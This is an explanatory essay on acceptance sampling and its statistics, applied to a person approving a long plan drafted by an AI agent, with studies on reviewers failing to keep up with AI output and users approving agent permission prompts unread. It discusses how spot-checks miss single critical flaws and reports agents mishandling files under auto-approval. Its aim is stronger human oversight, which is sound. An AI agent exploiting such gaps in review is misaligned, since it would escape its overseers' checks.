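# Acceptance sampling and spot-checking instead of reviewing every step

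## Why reviewers check a sample of steps

In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a random selection of items to decide whether to accept the whole set. Factories have used it since the 1920s to judge shipments of parts, and auditors use a similar method on company accounts. It applies just as well to any long piece of work that divides into units a person can judge right or wrong, such as a plan proposed by an AI agent (a program that carries out many-step tasks with little supervision).

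Suppose an agent has drafted a 1,000-step plan for moving a company's customer records from an old database to a new one, and one person must approve the plan before it runs. To check a step properly, she opens the files involved, works out what the step would do, and compares that with what the company wants. This takes about five minutes per step, so checking all 1,000 would take her 83 hours, or roughly two working weeks. She has one day, which is enough to check about 100.

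A reviewer with one day to check a 1,000-step plan could skim every step for 30 seconds, read the first 100 properly, read the 100 that look most dangerous, or read 100 chosen at random. Only the random sample lets her calculate anything about the 900 steps she doesn't read, because the first steps may be simpler than the rest, and the steps that look dangerous may have little in common with the ones that look dull.

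A *step* is one unit of a plan or a run of work that a reviewer can judge right or wrong. A *flaw* is an error in a step that a careful reviewer with enough time would reject, even if the actual reviewer misses it. The *batch*, known in quality control as a *lot*, is the set of steps that the approver accepts or rejects together, here all 1,000. *Full review* means checking every step in the batch. The *sampling fraction* is the share of steps the approver checks, here 10%, and a *clean sample* is one in which she finds no flaws. In a *random sample* of 100, every possible set of 100 steps has the same chance of being chosen.

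Suppose the reviewer checks her 100 steps and reports, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the plan's steps are flawed. She means that if more than 5% were flawed, at least 95 out of every 100 random samples of that size would contain more flaws than hers did. This *confidence level* describes how reliable her procedure is. If she always works this way, she will make a false claim of this kind at most about one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that this particular plan is good. To estimate that, she would also need to know roughly how good such plans usually are before review.

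### Where the method comes from

Western Electric, the manufacturing arm of the telephone company AT&T, already inspected samples in some form at the start of the 20th century. Harold Dodge, an engineer who worked there and at Bell Telephone Laboratories, wanted to know how many items an inspector needed to check in a large shipment. By 1927 he and his colleague Harry Romig had worked out tables of the sample sizes needed, which the *Bell System Technical Journal* published in 1941. The inspector counts the defective items in the sample. If the count is within a set limit, the shipment passes. Otherwise, the inspector checks every item in the shipment and removes the defective ones.

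Quality engineers still write the simplest plans this way. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of the American standards institute's engineering handbook, describes a plan as a pair of numbers (n, c). The inspector draws n items at random and rejects the lot if more than c, the *acceptance number*, are defective. The producer loses if the inspector rejects a good lot (the producer's risk), and the buyer loses if the inspector accepts a bad one (the consumer's risk). The person approving the 1,000-step plan is in the buyer's position, because they lose if they accept a bad plan.

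Inspectors have to sample ammunition because they test a shell by firing it, and testing every shell would leave none to use. Picatinny Arsenal, a US Army weapons plant, used sampling as early as 1934. In 1942 Dodge and Romig completed standard inspection tables for Army Ordnance, and the armed services learned to use them in intensive training courses. After the war the military issued its own sampling standard, MIL-STD-105. The Department of Defense cancelled the last version in 1995, but civilian standards still use its tables.

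Auditors had a different reason for sampling. Checking an invoice doesn't destroy it, but a large company records far more transactions in a year than an audit team could trace, and the auditor's opinion has to cover all of them. The approver's difficulty is closer to the auditor's. She could check all 1,000 steps, but that would take more time and money than anyone will spend. She may also see only this one plan, whereas the wartime inspectors' schemes assumed a supplier who kept sending lots, so that a run of poor ones led to tighter inspection and to rejected goods at the supplier's expense.

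### Output has outgrown review

The most detailed record of review falling behind comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers a goal of doubling, within twelve months, the number of pull requests each of them merged. (A pull request is a bundle of code changes submitted for checking before it joins the product.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time about 90% of pull requests carried its label for AI-made work. Total volume had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

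The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share in which a human reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at about half. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, so the drop doesn't mean that people slacked off. They handled the extra load with silent approvals, which looks like a limit on how much scrutiny one person can give.

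These are descriptive trends in one firm, where unlimited AI budgets and a management keen on the tools made conditions favourable. The study's careful comparison of each developer before and after adopting AI covers output but not review. He and colleagues did not detect a drop in quality, as the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. They point out that this measure misses many defects and gives little information about how hard the code will be to maintain.

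As a sampling fraction, 21% is generous, about double what the approver of the 1,000-step plan can manage. But reviewers chose which pull requests to comment on rather than drawing them at random, so the company cannot infer from the changes they examined how many faults are in the ones they let through unexamined. He and colleagues recommend that firms decide in advance which changes may go through without human review and keep track of the code that humans no longer look at.

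Coding agents also ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file, so in principle the user reviews every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. The high approval rate is weak evidence of poor review, since most commands are harmless. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment with paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command and 143 of 1,053 people stopped it. Anthropic published its figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, so they deserve some caution. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Plans may simply be wrong more often, or be more a matter of taste, but people do seem to push back more when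 they judge a plan than when they judge a command.

Independent surveys had similar results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They found that 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% approved some actions without close review. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners how they handle permission requests, allowing more than one answer. They found that 48% read the requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

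Neither survey drew a representative sample, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. The habit also seems to grow with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's usage data, that new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The number of approval prompts helps explain why. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, of which 80 involved automatic approval. Some of those users had chosen it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

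A user who clicks through 1,000 prompts and reads only the ones that catch her eye is also checking a sample, but she doesn't know how large it is or what it leaves out.

Ahuja (2026) goes further in *The Checking Problem*, arguing that the cost of checking limits where regulated firms can deploy AI more than the frequency of errors does. Ahuja tested four models on six document tasks from financial services, such as pulling fees out of fund documents and screening names against a reference list. Each model did each task in three set-ups, and Ahuja ran each of the 72 resulting configurations three times. In a single demonstration, 57 configurations produced a fully correct result. Only 32 met a stricter standard of 99% accuracy over all runs, repeatable answers, genuine citations and confidence scores that separated right answers from wrong ones.

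Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person must check to keep the remaining errors to 1% of all items. For a tool that gives bare answers, the figure was 100%, because the reviewer has no basis for skipping anything. Making the tool cite its sources and state its confidence cut the figure to 49%, and having it also check its own work cut it to 44%. On cases that Ahuja had held back, however, errors stayed within the limit in only 17 of 20 configurations with citations and 16 of 20 with self-checking. If the 49% carried over to the database plan, the approver would have to check 490 steps, nearly five times as many as she can check in a day.

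The strong form of the claim goes beyond this evidence. Ahuja concedes that accuracy was among the reasons for failure in 22 of the 25 configurations that passed the demonstration but missed the stricter standard. The study included no actual deployments, and its single author used a modest set of tasks, four of which relied on synthetic documents. The argument is most convincing when checking an answer takes nearly as long as producing it. When checking is quick, a tool can be worth using even if a person checks everything.

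The 100% figure also assumes that the reviewer can cut her workload only by sorting the output by how doubtful it looks. On the fee-extraction task, every model in every set-up scored 100%, so a person reviewing all the plain tool's output would have found no errors. She could have established that errors were rare by checking a random sample, with much less effort and no confidence scores.

### Two questions about the same plan

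Name screening, another of Ahuja's tasks, shows the limit of that saving. The tool compares every party named in a document with a list of 36 entries and reports the matches. If it misses one, Ahuja writes, the result is "a regulatory incident". Yet the review calculation uses the same tolerance, 1% of items, for every task, so a tool could stay within it and still miss a listed name. In the 1,000-step plan, a 1% tolerance would allow any ten steps to be wrong, however serious the errors.

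So the approver may be worried about two kinds of flaw. *Scattered flaws* affect many steps, but none ruins the project by itself. For example, 40 steps in a 1,000-step plan might write dates in the wrong format, and somebody would have to correct each error. A *critical flaw* can ruin the project even if it is the only flaw. For example, step 612 might delete the old database before any step has confirmed that the copy is complete, while the other 999 steps are perfect. The plan that destroys the customer records has a flaw rate of 0.1%, compared with 4% for the plan with the date errors.

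Random sampling is a good way to estimate how many steps are wrong. If a reviewer checks 100 of 1,000 steps chosen at random, what she finds is evidence about the 900 she did not check. Sampling is much less useful for finding out whether any step is fatally wrong. A random sample of 100 has a nine in ten chance of leaving out step 612, for example, and the good steps she reads are hardly evidence about that one. To find out whether there is a fatal error, she has to search where one could be, or have the work arranged so that such an error shows up in many places.

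Developers already make something like this distinction by instinct. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But instinct is not a reliable safeguard. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of the seven action types.

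Whether a flaw is critical also depends on the rest of the plan. If the company has a tested backup of the old database, a flaw in step 612 wastes only an afternoon and causes some embarrassment. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relies on backups and version control to keep an agent's mistakes recoverable. Before checking any steps, the approver can therefore reduce the number of possible critical flaws by insisting on a backup and on a pause before anything irreversible.

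Before she draws the sample, the reviewer should write down how many wrong steps she would tolerate and which single errors she would not tolerate at all. Sampling can test the plan against that number, but it can miss a single error, so she has to check for the listed errors directly.

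## What a sample with no flaws in it proves

Suppose the approver draws 100 of the 1,000 steps at random, spends her day checking them and finds no flaws. Her conclusions about the plan depend on which flawed plans would often have given the same result. A plan with 200 flawed steps would almost never produce a clean sample of 100, but the plan whose only flaw is in step 612 usually would. The calculations below assume that she recognises every flaw she looks at, which real reviewers do not.

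### The chance of finding at least one flaw

Write N for the number of steps in the batch, n for the number she checks and K for the number that are flawed. Let C(a, b) stand for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. She could draw C(N, n) different samples, and random drawing makes them all equally likely. A sample misses every flaw only if all its steps come from the N − K good ones, and C(N − K, n) samples fit that description. The detection probability, meaning the chance that the review finds at least one of the flaws present, is therefore

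1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

This formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the general version, which adds up the chances of finding 0, 1, 2 and so on up to c defective items, where c is the acceptance number. Setting c to zero leaves the fraction above.

It is easier to see what the formula does by placing the flaws one at a time. With 100 of 1,000 steps checked, the first flaw escapes if it sits in one of the 900 unread steps, a chance of 900/1,000. If it does, the second flaw escapes with a chance of 899/999, because one unread step is already taken. Multiplying the two gives 0.81, so she has a 19% chance of finding at least one of two flaws. The later fractions are always slightly smaller than the first, but not by much, so she can treat them all as equal and use

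1 − (1 − n/N)^K

This shortcut understates the detection probability a little. For ten flaws and 100 checks it gives 65.1%, and the exact figure is 65.3%.

For the 1,000-step plan, the exact formula gives these results:

| Flawed steps in the plan (K) | Chance that 100 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 2 | 19% | 777 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
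| 40 | 98.6% | 71 |
| 50 | 99.6% | 57 |

(For two flaws, 776 checks fall short of 95% by about two parts in a million.)

One day's reading has a 98.6% chance of turning up at least one of the 40 steps with wrongly written dates, and 71 checks would have been enough for 95%. To have a 95% chance of catching the premature deletion in step 612, she would have to read 950 steps. The remaining 50 would take her about four hours, so she might as well read the whole plan.

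### The rule of three

Often she has no particular number of flaws in mind and wants to know how bad the plan could be. Suppose a share p of the steps is flawed and the plan is much longer than the sample. Each step she draws is good with probability 1 − p, so all n are good with probability (1 − p)^n. She looks for the value of p at which this falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n.

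If the flaw rate were above 3/n, her sample would have contained at least one flaw more than 95% of the time. She can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the flaw rate is no higher than 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications, but only for samples larger than 30. With ten clean checks, the rule gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

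For the approver's 100 clean checks, the rule gives a bound of 3%, or 30 flawed steps. The hypergeometric formula lowers this to 28 because it accounts for the 100 steps she has already cleared. For a plan of 10,000 steps, a clean sample of 300 would take her 25 hours to check and give a bound of 1%, so the plan might still contain about 100 flawed steps (97 by the exact formula). She may report that flaws are rare, with at least 99% of the steps probably sound, but not that the whole plan is sound. The company may accept 100 flaws that take ten minutes each to fix, since repairs would total at most about 17 hours, but a 1% bound is not reassuring if one of those flaws would delete the old database.

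The bound is also a poor estimate of the actual flaw rate, since it is the highest rate that the sample fails to rule out. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how using it as an estimate can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Taking that as the actual rate, and assuming that one child in 250,000 has the disorder, gives a 1.8% chance that she was ill. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, gives a 5.3% chance, about three times as high.

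An approver could make the same mistake with an automated checker that has raised no false alarms on 300 good steps. If she takes its false-alarm rate to be 1% and thinks one step in 1,000 is flawed, she will conclude that a warning about step 612 is about 91% likely to be false. If the real rate is 0.1%, the warning is about as likely to be right as wrong.

### Why plan length matters for one claim and hardly at all for the other

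A clean sample of 300 supports very different claims about plans of different lengths, depending on what the approver is asking:

| Steps in the plan | Most flaws consistent with a clean sample of 300 (95% confidence) | As a share of the plan | Chance of catching a single flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 97 | 0.97% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 992 | 0.99% | 0.3% |

If a plan grows a hundredfold and the sample size stays the same, the bound on the flaw rate barely changes, but the chance of catching a single flaw falls by a factor of 100.

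This follows from the shortcut formula. The chance of missing every flaw is about (1 − n/N)^K, which for a small sampling fraction is close to e^(−Kn/N). If a fixed share p of the steps is flawed, then K = pN and the N cancels, leaving e^(−pn). For a given p, the chance therefore depends on the sample size and not on the plan's length. In a longer plan each flaw is less likely to be in the sample, but there are proportionally more flaws. If the plan has just one flaw however long it is, K stays at 1, and the chance of finding the flaw is the chance that the approver reads that step, which is the sampling fraction n/N.

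If a reviewer reports that she checked 300 steps and found no flaws, her manager can judge a claim about the rate of flaws. To judge a claim that no fatal flaw is present, the manager also needs to know how many steps there were in total. A fixed policy such as "check 10% of every plan" gives the same 10% chance of catching a lone flaw in any plan, but a clean result supports a much weaker claim about the flaw rate in a short plan than in a long one. In a 100-step plan, for example, ten clean checks leave room for roughly a quarter of the steps to be flawed.

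### How probable it is that every step is right

The 95% in these bounds describes the reviewing procedure, but the approver's boss is more likely to ask how probable it is that this plan has no flaws. To answer, the approver has to say what she believed about the plan before she looked, which statisticians call a *prior*, and update that belief using Bayes' theorem.

The simplest prior treats every possible number of flaws, from 0 to N, as equally likely. Each number then starts with probability 1/(N + 1). After a clean sample, each becomes more or less probable in proportion to how often it would have produced one, which is C(N − K, n)/C(N, n). For K = 0 that value is 1. Adding up the values for all K from 0 to N gives (N + 1)/(n + 1), by a standard identity for sums of binomial coefficients. The probability that the plan is flawless is 1 divided by that sum:

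(n + 1) / (N + 1)

This is related to Laplace's *rule of succession*, an 18th-century formula for the chance that an event that has happened every time so far will happen again. If the approver checks 100 of 1,000 steps and finds no flaws, the chance that all 1,000 are clean is 101/1,001, or about 10%. To reach 95%, she would have to check 950 steps, the same number that would give her a 95% chance of catching a single flaw.

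The 10% depends heavily on the prior, though it looks neutral. If every number of flaws is equally likely before any review, the expected number is 500 and the chance that the plan is flawless is 1 in 1,001. The clean sample raises that chance a hundredfold because it nearly rules out hundreds of flaws, which no sensible person would have expected.

Suppose instead that she knows this agent well, and thinks nine in ten of its plans are flawless and the rest have exactly one flaw. Her clean sample raises the probability of a flawless plan only from 90% to 90.9%, because a plan with one flaw would also have given a clean sample nine times out of ten. If she had started at 50%, she would end at 52.6%. In both cases, a day's work has hardly changed her estimate of whether the plan has a single flaw.

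Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a car-parts supplier that has delivered a million parts, three of them defective, and now delivers a new lot of 1,000. Baudin uses a formula from the physicist E. T. Jaynes to calculate that, before any inspection, the lot has a 99.6% probability of containing no defects. To reach 99.9%, an inspector has to check 760 of the parts and find them all good. Baudin concludes that sampling isn't worth doing for such a supplier, and recommends building quick checks of every part into the production process.

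Using a prior meant to express no knowledge doesn't settle the matter either. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer, which has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three bounds the risk at 1.8%, and a uniform prior gives almost the same figure. But some other priors that statisticians regard as uninformative can put the 95% bound arbitrarily close to zero after a clean record. Since any of these priors could count as neutral, none of the resulting bounds is objective.

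Winkler and colleagues prefer that the analyst write down what is actually known beforehand. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 patients in 10,000, and an analyst might be 95% sure in advance that the new one is no more than five times as risky. With that starting belief, the upper bound on the new agent's risk drops to 0.11% after 167 patients without a reaction, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

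I find this argument persuasive for a doctor choosing between two drugs, but harder to apply to approving a plan. The person with the most confident prior about the agent may be the one who built it or wants the project to go ahead. The rule of three is useful in practice because nobody can shrink its bound by insisting that the agent is usually very good. An approver can sensibly report the bound and, separately, her own estimate with the record it is based on.

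### When every step must be right

Some plans work only if every step does. The approver might hope to avoid reading the whole of such a plan by establishing from earlier work that the agent's flaw rate is low enough. A short calculation gives how low the rate must be.

If each step independently has a chance p of being flawed, then 1,000 steps are all good with probability (1 − p)^1,000. For this to be 95%, p must be about 0.005%, or one flaw in 19,500 steps. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, a reviewer needs n checks with no flaws, where (1 − p)^n is 5%, so n is about 58,000. At five minutes each, those checks would take more than two years of full-time work, while reviewing all 1,000 steps would take two weeks. This much checking makes sense only if the company can use the result for many later plans, and only if those plans are similar enough to the checked work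 for the result to apply.

The agent would also need to be far better than the standard to be likely to pass. The test is designed so that an agent with a true flaw rate of exactly one in 19,500 has only a 5% chance of getting through 58,000 checks without a flaw. For a 95% chance of passing, the agent would need a rate of about one flaw in 1.1 million steps. If the checks found one flaw, the approver would need about 92,000 checks in total to support the same claim.

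*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a Bayesian calculation for a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). If we count steps instead of hours, 1,000 clean steps give an even chance that the next 1,000 are also clean. Raising that chance to 95% takes 19,000 clean steps.

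The figure is lower than 58,000 because the calculation averages over all the flaw rates that the record doesn't rule out, while the confidence bound has to hold even at the worst of them. Littlewood and Strigini say the two approaches usually agree to within a factor of ten, as they do here, where they differ by a factor of three. By either method, the approver must check many times more steps than the plan contains.

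If a development method has succeeded on all n of its products, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). An agent that has produced ten flawless plans, each checked in full, would have an 11 in 12 chance of producing another, and it would need 18 to reach 95%. This test is slightly easier than requiring 19,000 flawless steps because the observer starts by giving each plan an even chance of being flawless, which is generous for a plan of 1,000 steps.

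Littlewood and Strigini wrote about software whose failure can kill. Critical systems on civil airliners were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By their formula, an observer who starts with no opinion must see the software run for a billion hours without failing before there is an even chance that it will run for another billion without failing.

A strong prior can make up for the missing evidence, but then the conclusion comes mostly from the prior. In one example, an observer tests a system for a thousand hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have believed before the test that the chance was already 46%.

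Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, came to the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They start from the approver's formula, in which n inputs produce at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n if each input has a chance p of making the program fail. They then consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until its first failure would take over a million years on average. Running 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli say testers can rarely afford more than ten.

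Repairing each fault as it appears and projecting the improvement forward doesn't help much. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which removing successive bugs had cut one program's failure probability from 98% to 0.08% per input. When they extended the trend line to the level an aircraft would need, it implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testers have to watch the repaired program run for a long time before they can trust it even as much as they did before. The same objection applies to an approver who corrects a flaw in a plan and then counts all her earlier clean checks towards the corrected version.

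Safety regulators have faced this difficulty for decades. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

The obstacle is the total time the checks take, so fast checks can overcome it. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system which handles only one input a month could be tested to the one-in-a-billion standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that such cases are unusual, partly because the tester must also work out whether each answer is right. Most of the approver's work is judging whether each step is right. A program that could do this in one second per step would judge 58,000 steps in about 16 hours.

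The approver would then have to trust her one-second checker. Looking back at their earlier paper in *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, and that confidence now depended more on whether the test equipment was sound and whether the *oracle*, the part that decides if an answer is correct, could be trusted. They also object to readers who credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that somebody can collect. If the approver's checker passes one in ten flawed steps, its 58,000 clean results support a bound on the flaw rate about 11% higher than she thinks. If it never recognises a certain kind of flaw, the results support no bound on that kind.

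## Designing an acceptance sampling plan

If a sample of 100 steps has no flaws, the approver can say that probably no more than about 3% of the plan's steps are flawed. She also needs a rule for what to do if she finds one flaw, or three. If she decides after seeing the count, she can rationalize accepting almost any result. An acceptance sampling plan therefore fixes the sample size n and the acceptance number c before she draws any steps.

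### Deciding what to count

The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last version of MIL-STD-105, requires each batch to contain units of one type, made under essentially the same conditions at about the same time. The 1,000-step plan meets this requirement if one agent wrote it in one go. But if one agent wrote 800 steps that copy tables and another wrote 200 that set access permissions, an overall flaw rate of 1% could mean that 5% of the permission steps are wrong and all the copying steps are correct. The approver would do better to sample the two sets as separate batches.

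She also needs a written rule for what makes a step flawed. The ISO standard *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (1999) distinguishes an item that breaks a stated requirement from one that fails in use. A step that names a temporary file against company convention breaks a requirement but does no harm. If the approver counts such steps as flawed, she may reject a plan that would have worked. The standard also allows a buyer to set different acceptance numbers for serious and minor faults in the same sample, and to inspect every item for faults classed as critical.

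### Two flaw rates and two risks

The approver next chooses a flaw rate she wants to accept and a higher one she wants to reject. Quality engineers call the lower rate the *acceptable quality level* (AQL) and the higher one the *rejectable quality level*, which NIST calls the lot tolerance percent defective. In *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, written for US military testers, Truett (2013) frames the choice as two questions: what level of performance do I want to pass, and what level do I want to fail?

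Repair time is a good guide to how many flawed steps to accept. If a date error takes ten minutes to fix, fixing ten takes less than two hours, which is probably less trouble than sending the plan back. Fixing fifty would take more than eight hours, and that many errors would suggest that the agent had misunderstood the job. So the approver decides to accept plans with 1% of steps flawed and reject plans with 5%.

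A plan that sets only one failure rate can reject systems that are better than required, as Truett shows. Suppose a system may fail at most 10% of the time, and testers have 50 trials. If they want no more than a 10% chance of passing a system that fails exactly 10% of the time, they can allow only one failure. A system that fails 5% of the time, half the limit, then has only a 28% chance of passing. Any test that rarely passes a system at the limit will also rarely pass one slightly better, unless the testers run many more trials.

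The approver also has to choose how often she will tolerate each kind of error. By convention, the producer's risk, the chance of rejecting a batch at the acceptable rate, is 5%, and the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting one at the rejectable rate, is 10%, though NIST gives a typical range of 1% to 20% for both. If a rejected plan takes the agent ten minutes to redraft, the approver can tolerate a much higher producer's risk than a factory that has to take back a truckload of parts.

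### Solving for the sample size

If K of the N steps are flawed, the chance that she finds c or fewer in a sample of n is

Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), adding up from i = 0 to i = c

She needs a pair (n, c) for which this is at least 95% when K is 10 and at most 10% when K is 50. Grubbs (1949), in *On Designing Single Sampling Inspection Plans*, published tables for finding such pairs when the batch is much larger than the sample. A computer can now search directly. For each acceptance number, starting at zero, it finds the smallest sample that holds the consumer's risk to 10%, then checks whether a good plan would usually pass. For the 1,000-step plan it gives:

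| Acceptance number (c) | Smallest sample that lets through at most 10% of plans with 50 flaws | Chance that a plan with 10 flaws passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 64% |
| 1 | 75 | 83% |
| 2 | 102 | 93% |
| 3 | 128 | 97% |

The search stops at 128 checks with up to three flaws allowed, which would take her nearly 11 hours.

The sample size depends most on the gap between the acceptable rate and the rate at which batches should be rejected. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives an example for a batch of 500 with an acceptable rate of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. Rejecting batches at 15% takes a sample of 51, while rejecting them at 8% takes 226, nearly half the batch.

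The approver has time for only 100 checks, which is too few to meet both targets. If she allows one flaw in the sample, she accepts only 3% of the plans with 50 flaws, but also only 74% of the plans with ten. If she allows three, she accepts 99% of the plans with ten flaws, but also 24% of those with 50. If she allows two, she accepts 93% of the plans with ten flaws and 11% of those with 50. This nearly meets both targets, so she chooses n = 100 and c = 2.

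### The operating characteristic curve

The operating characteristic curve shows a sampling plan's probability of acceptance at every flaw rate, not only at two points. Bell Telephone Laboratories called such curves "probability of acceptance curves" in the 1920s. According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, the present name came from H. H. Zornig, an army colonel who ran the Ballistic Research Laboratories in Maryland just before the Second World War and was not a statistician.

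To calculate one point, suppose that each step has a 2% chance of being flawed. The chance of no flaws in 100 is 0.98^100, or 13.3%. The chance of exactly one is 100 × 0.02 × 0.98^99, or 27.1%. For exactly two there are 4,950 possible pairs, so the chance is 4,950 × 0.02² × 0.98^98, or 27.3%. These add up to 68%. The same sum at other rates gives the curve, with the figures for a plan that allows no flaws alongside:

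| True flaw rate | Accepted with n = 100, c = 2 | Accepted with n = 100, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 61% |
| 1% | 92% | 37% |
| 2% | 68% | 13% |
| 3% | 42% | 5% |
| 4% | 23% | 2% |
| 5% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 8% | 1% | 0.02% |

(For a plan of exactly 1,000 steps, the first column's figures at 1%, 2% and 5% are 93%, 68% and 11%, because the sample uses up a tenth of the batch.)

The curve falls slowly, so a plan with 3% of its steps flawed, three times the rate she called acceptable, still passes 42% of the time. She can lower that figure by checking more steps or by allowing fewer flaws in the sample. But the table shows that at c = 0 she would reject nearly two-thirds of the plans she meant to accept.

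Acceptance is also weaker evidence of a low flaw rate than a sample with no flaws. If she finds two flaws and accepts the plan, her 95% upper bound on the flaw rate is about 6%, twice the bound from finding none. She should report the number of flaws along with her decision.

### What an acceptable quality limit promises

Many buyers look up a plan in a published table by batch size and AQL, without ever drawing a curve. They then say that a batch "passed at an AQL of 1.5%", which is easily misread as a guarantee that no more than 1.5% of the batch is defective.

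For batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an AQL of 1.5%, the MIL-STD-105 tables give a sample of 125 and an acceptance number of 5. A batch of 2,000 steps would pass 99% of the time if 1.5% of the steps were flawed. If 5% were flawed, more than three times the AQL, it would still pass about 40% of the time. A supplier can therefore use the AQL to see what quality will nearly always pass, but a buyer can learn very little from it about how bad an accepted batch could be.

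The Department of Defense warns that the AQL alone doesn't identify the chances of accepting or rejecting individual lots. ISO's 1999 edition defines the AQL as the worst tolerable process average for a continuing series of lots, and says the idea applies only when the buyer uses the rules for tightening and stopping inspection. Both also say that setting an AQL gives the supplier no right to deliver defective items. The approver who sees only one plan should ignore the AQL and look up the flaw rate at which the chance of acceptance drops to 10%. For her own plan, that rate is a little over 5%.

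### Sampling a fixed percentage

Before statistical tables became common, *Statistical Quality Control* explains, firms often inspected a fixed share of each batch, such as 10%, and accepted it if they found nothing wrong. They assumed that equal percentages gave equal protection. Suppose 4% of the items are defective:

| Batch size | 10% sample | Chance of acceptance with c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 81% |
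| 100 | 10 | 65% |
| 200 | 20 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.35% |

When the number of checks is proportional to lot size, a supplier whose goods are 4% defective has a strong motive to deliver them in lots of 50. A team that wants its agent's work approved could do the same by submitting 20 plans of 50 steps instead of one plan of 1,000. This could happen without any bad intent, since shorter plans are a reasonable thing to ask for. The approver can avoid the problem by making the same number of checks on every plan, whatever its length, or by treating the 20 short plans as one batch.

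### Requiring zero flaws

An acceptance number of zero is less strict than it looks. *Statistical Quality Control* attributes its popularity among untrained planners to "the illusion that if the sample is perfect, the lot will be perfect". In the book's example, a stable process makes 4% of its items defective, and an inspector samples 5 items from each lot of 50. He rejects 18.5% of the lots, but the lots he accepts are still 3.6% defective on average.

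If the process gives each item the same independent 4% chance of a defect, a clean sample of five gives him no information about the other 45 items. Those are still 4% defective on average, so the defect rate for the whole batch is 45/50 of 4%, or 3.6%. The whole improvement comes from the five items he inspected. Sampling sorts batches usefully only when some batches are worse than others, which is the core of the statistician W. Edwards Deming's objection to acceptance sampling.

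A sample of 44 with an acceptance number of zero limits the consumer's risk as well as a sample of 128 with an acceptance number of three. Zero therefore keeps out bad batches with the smallest sample, which suits anyone who doesn't mind rejecting good ones. In 1996 the Department of Defense issued a new standard, MIL-STD-1916, in which every acceptance number is zero, reasoning that buyers committed to continuous improvement wouldn't want a table that tolerates a set level of defects. An approver whose agent can redraft a plan in minutes might well choose zero too.

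### Checking in stages

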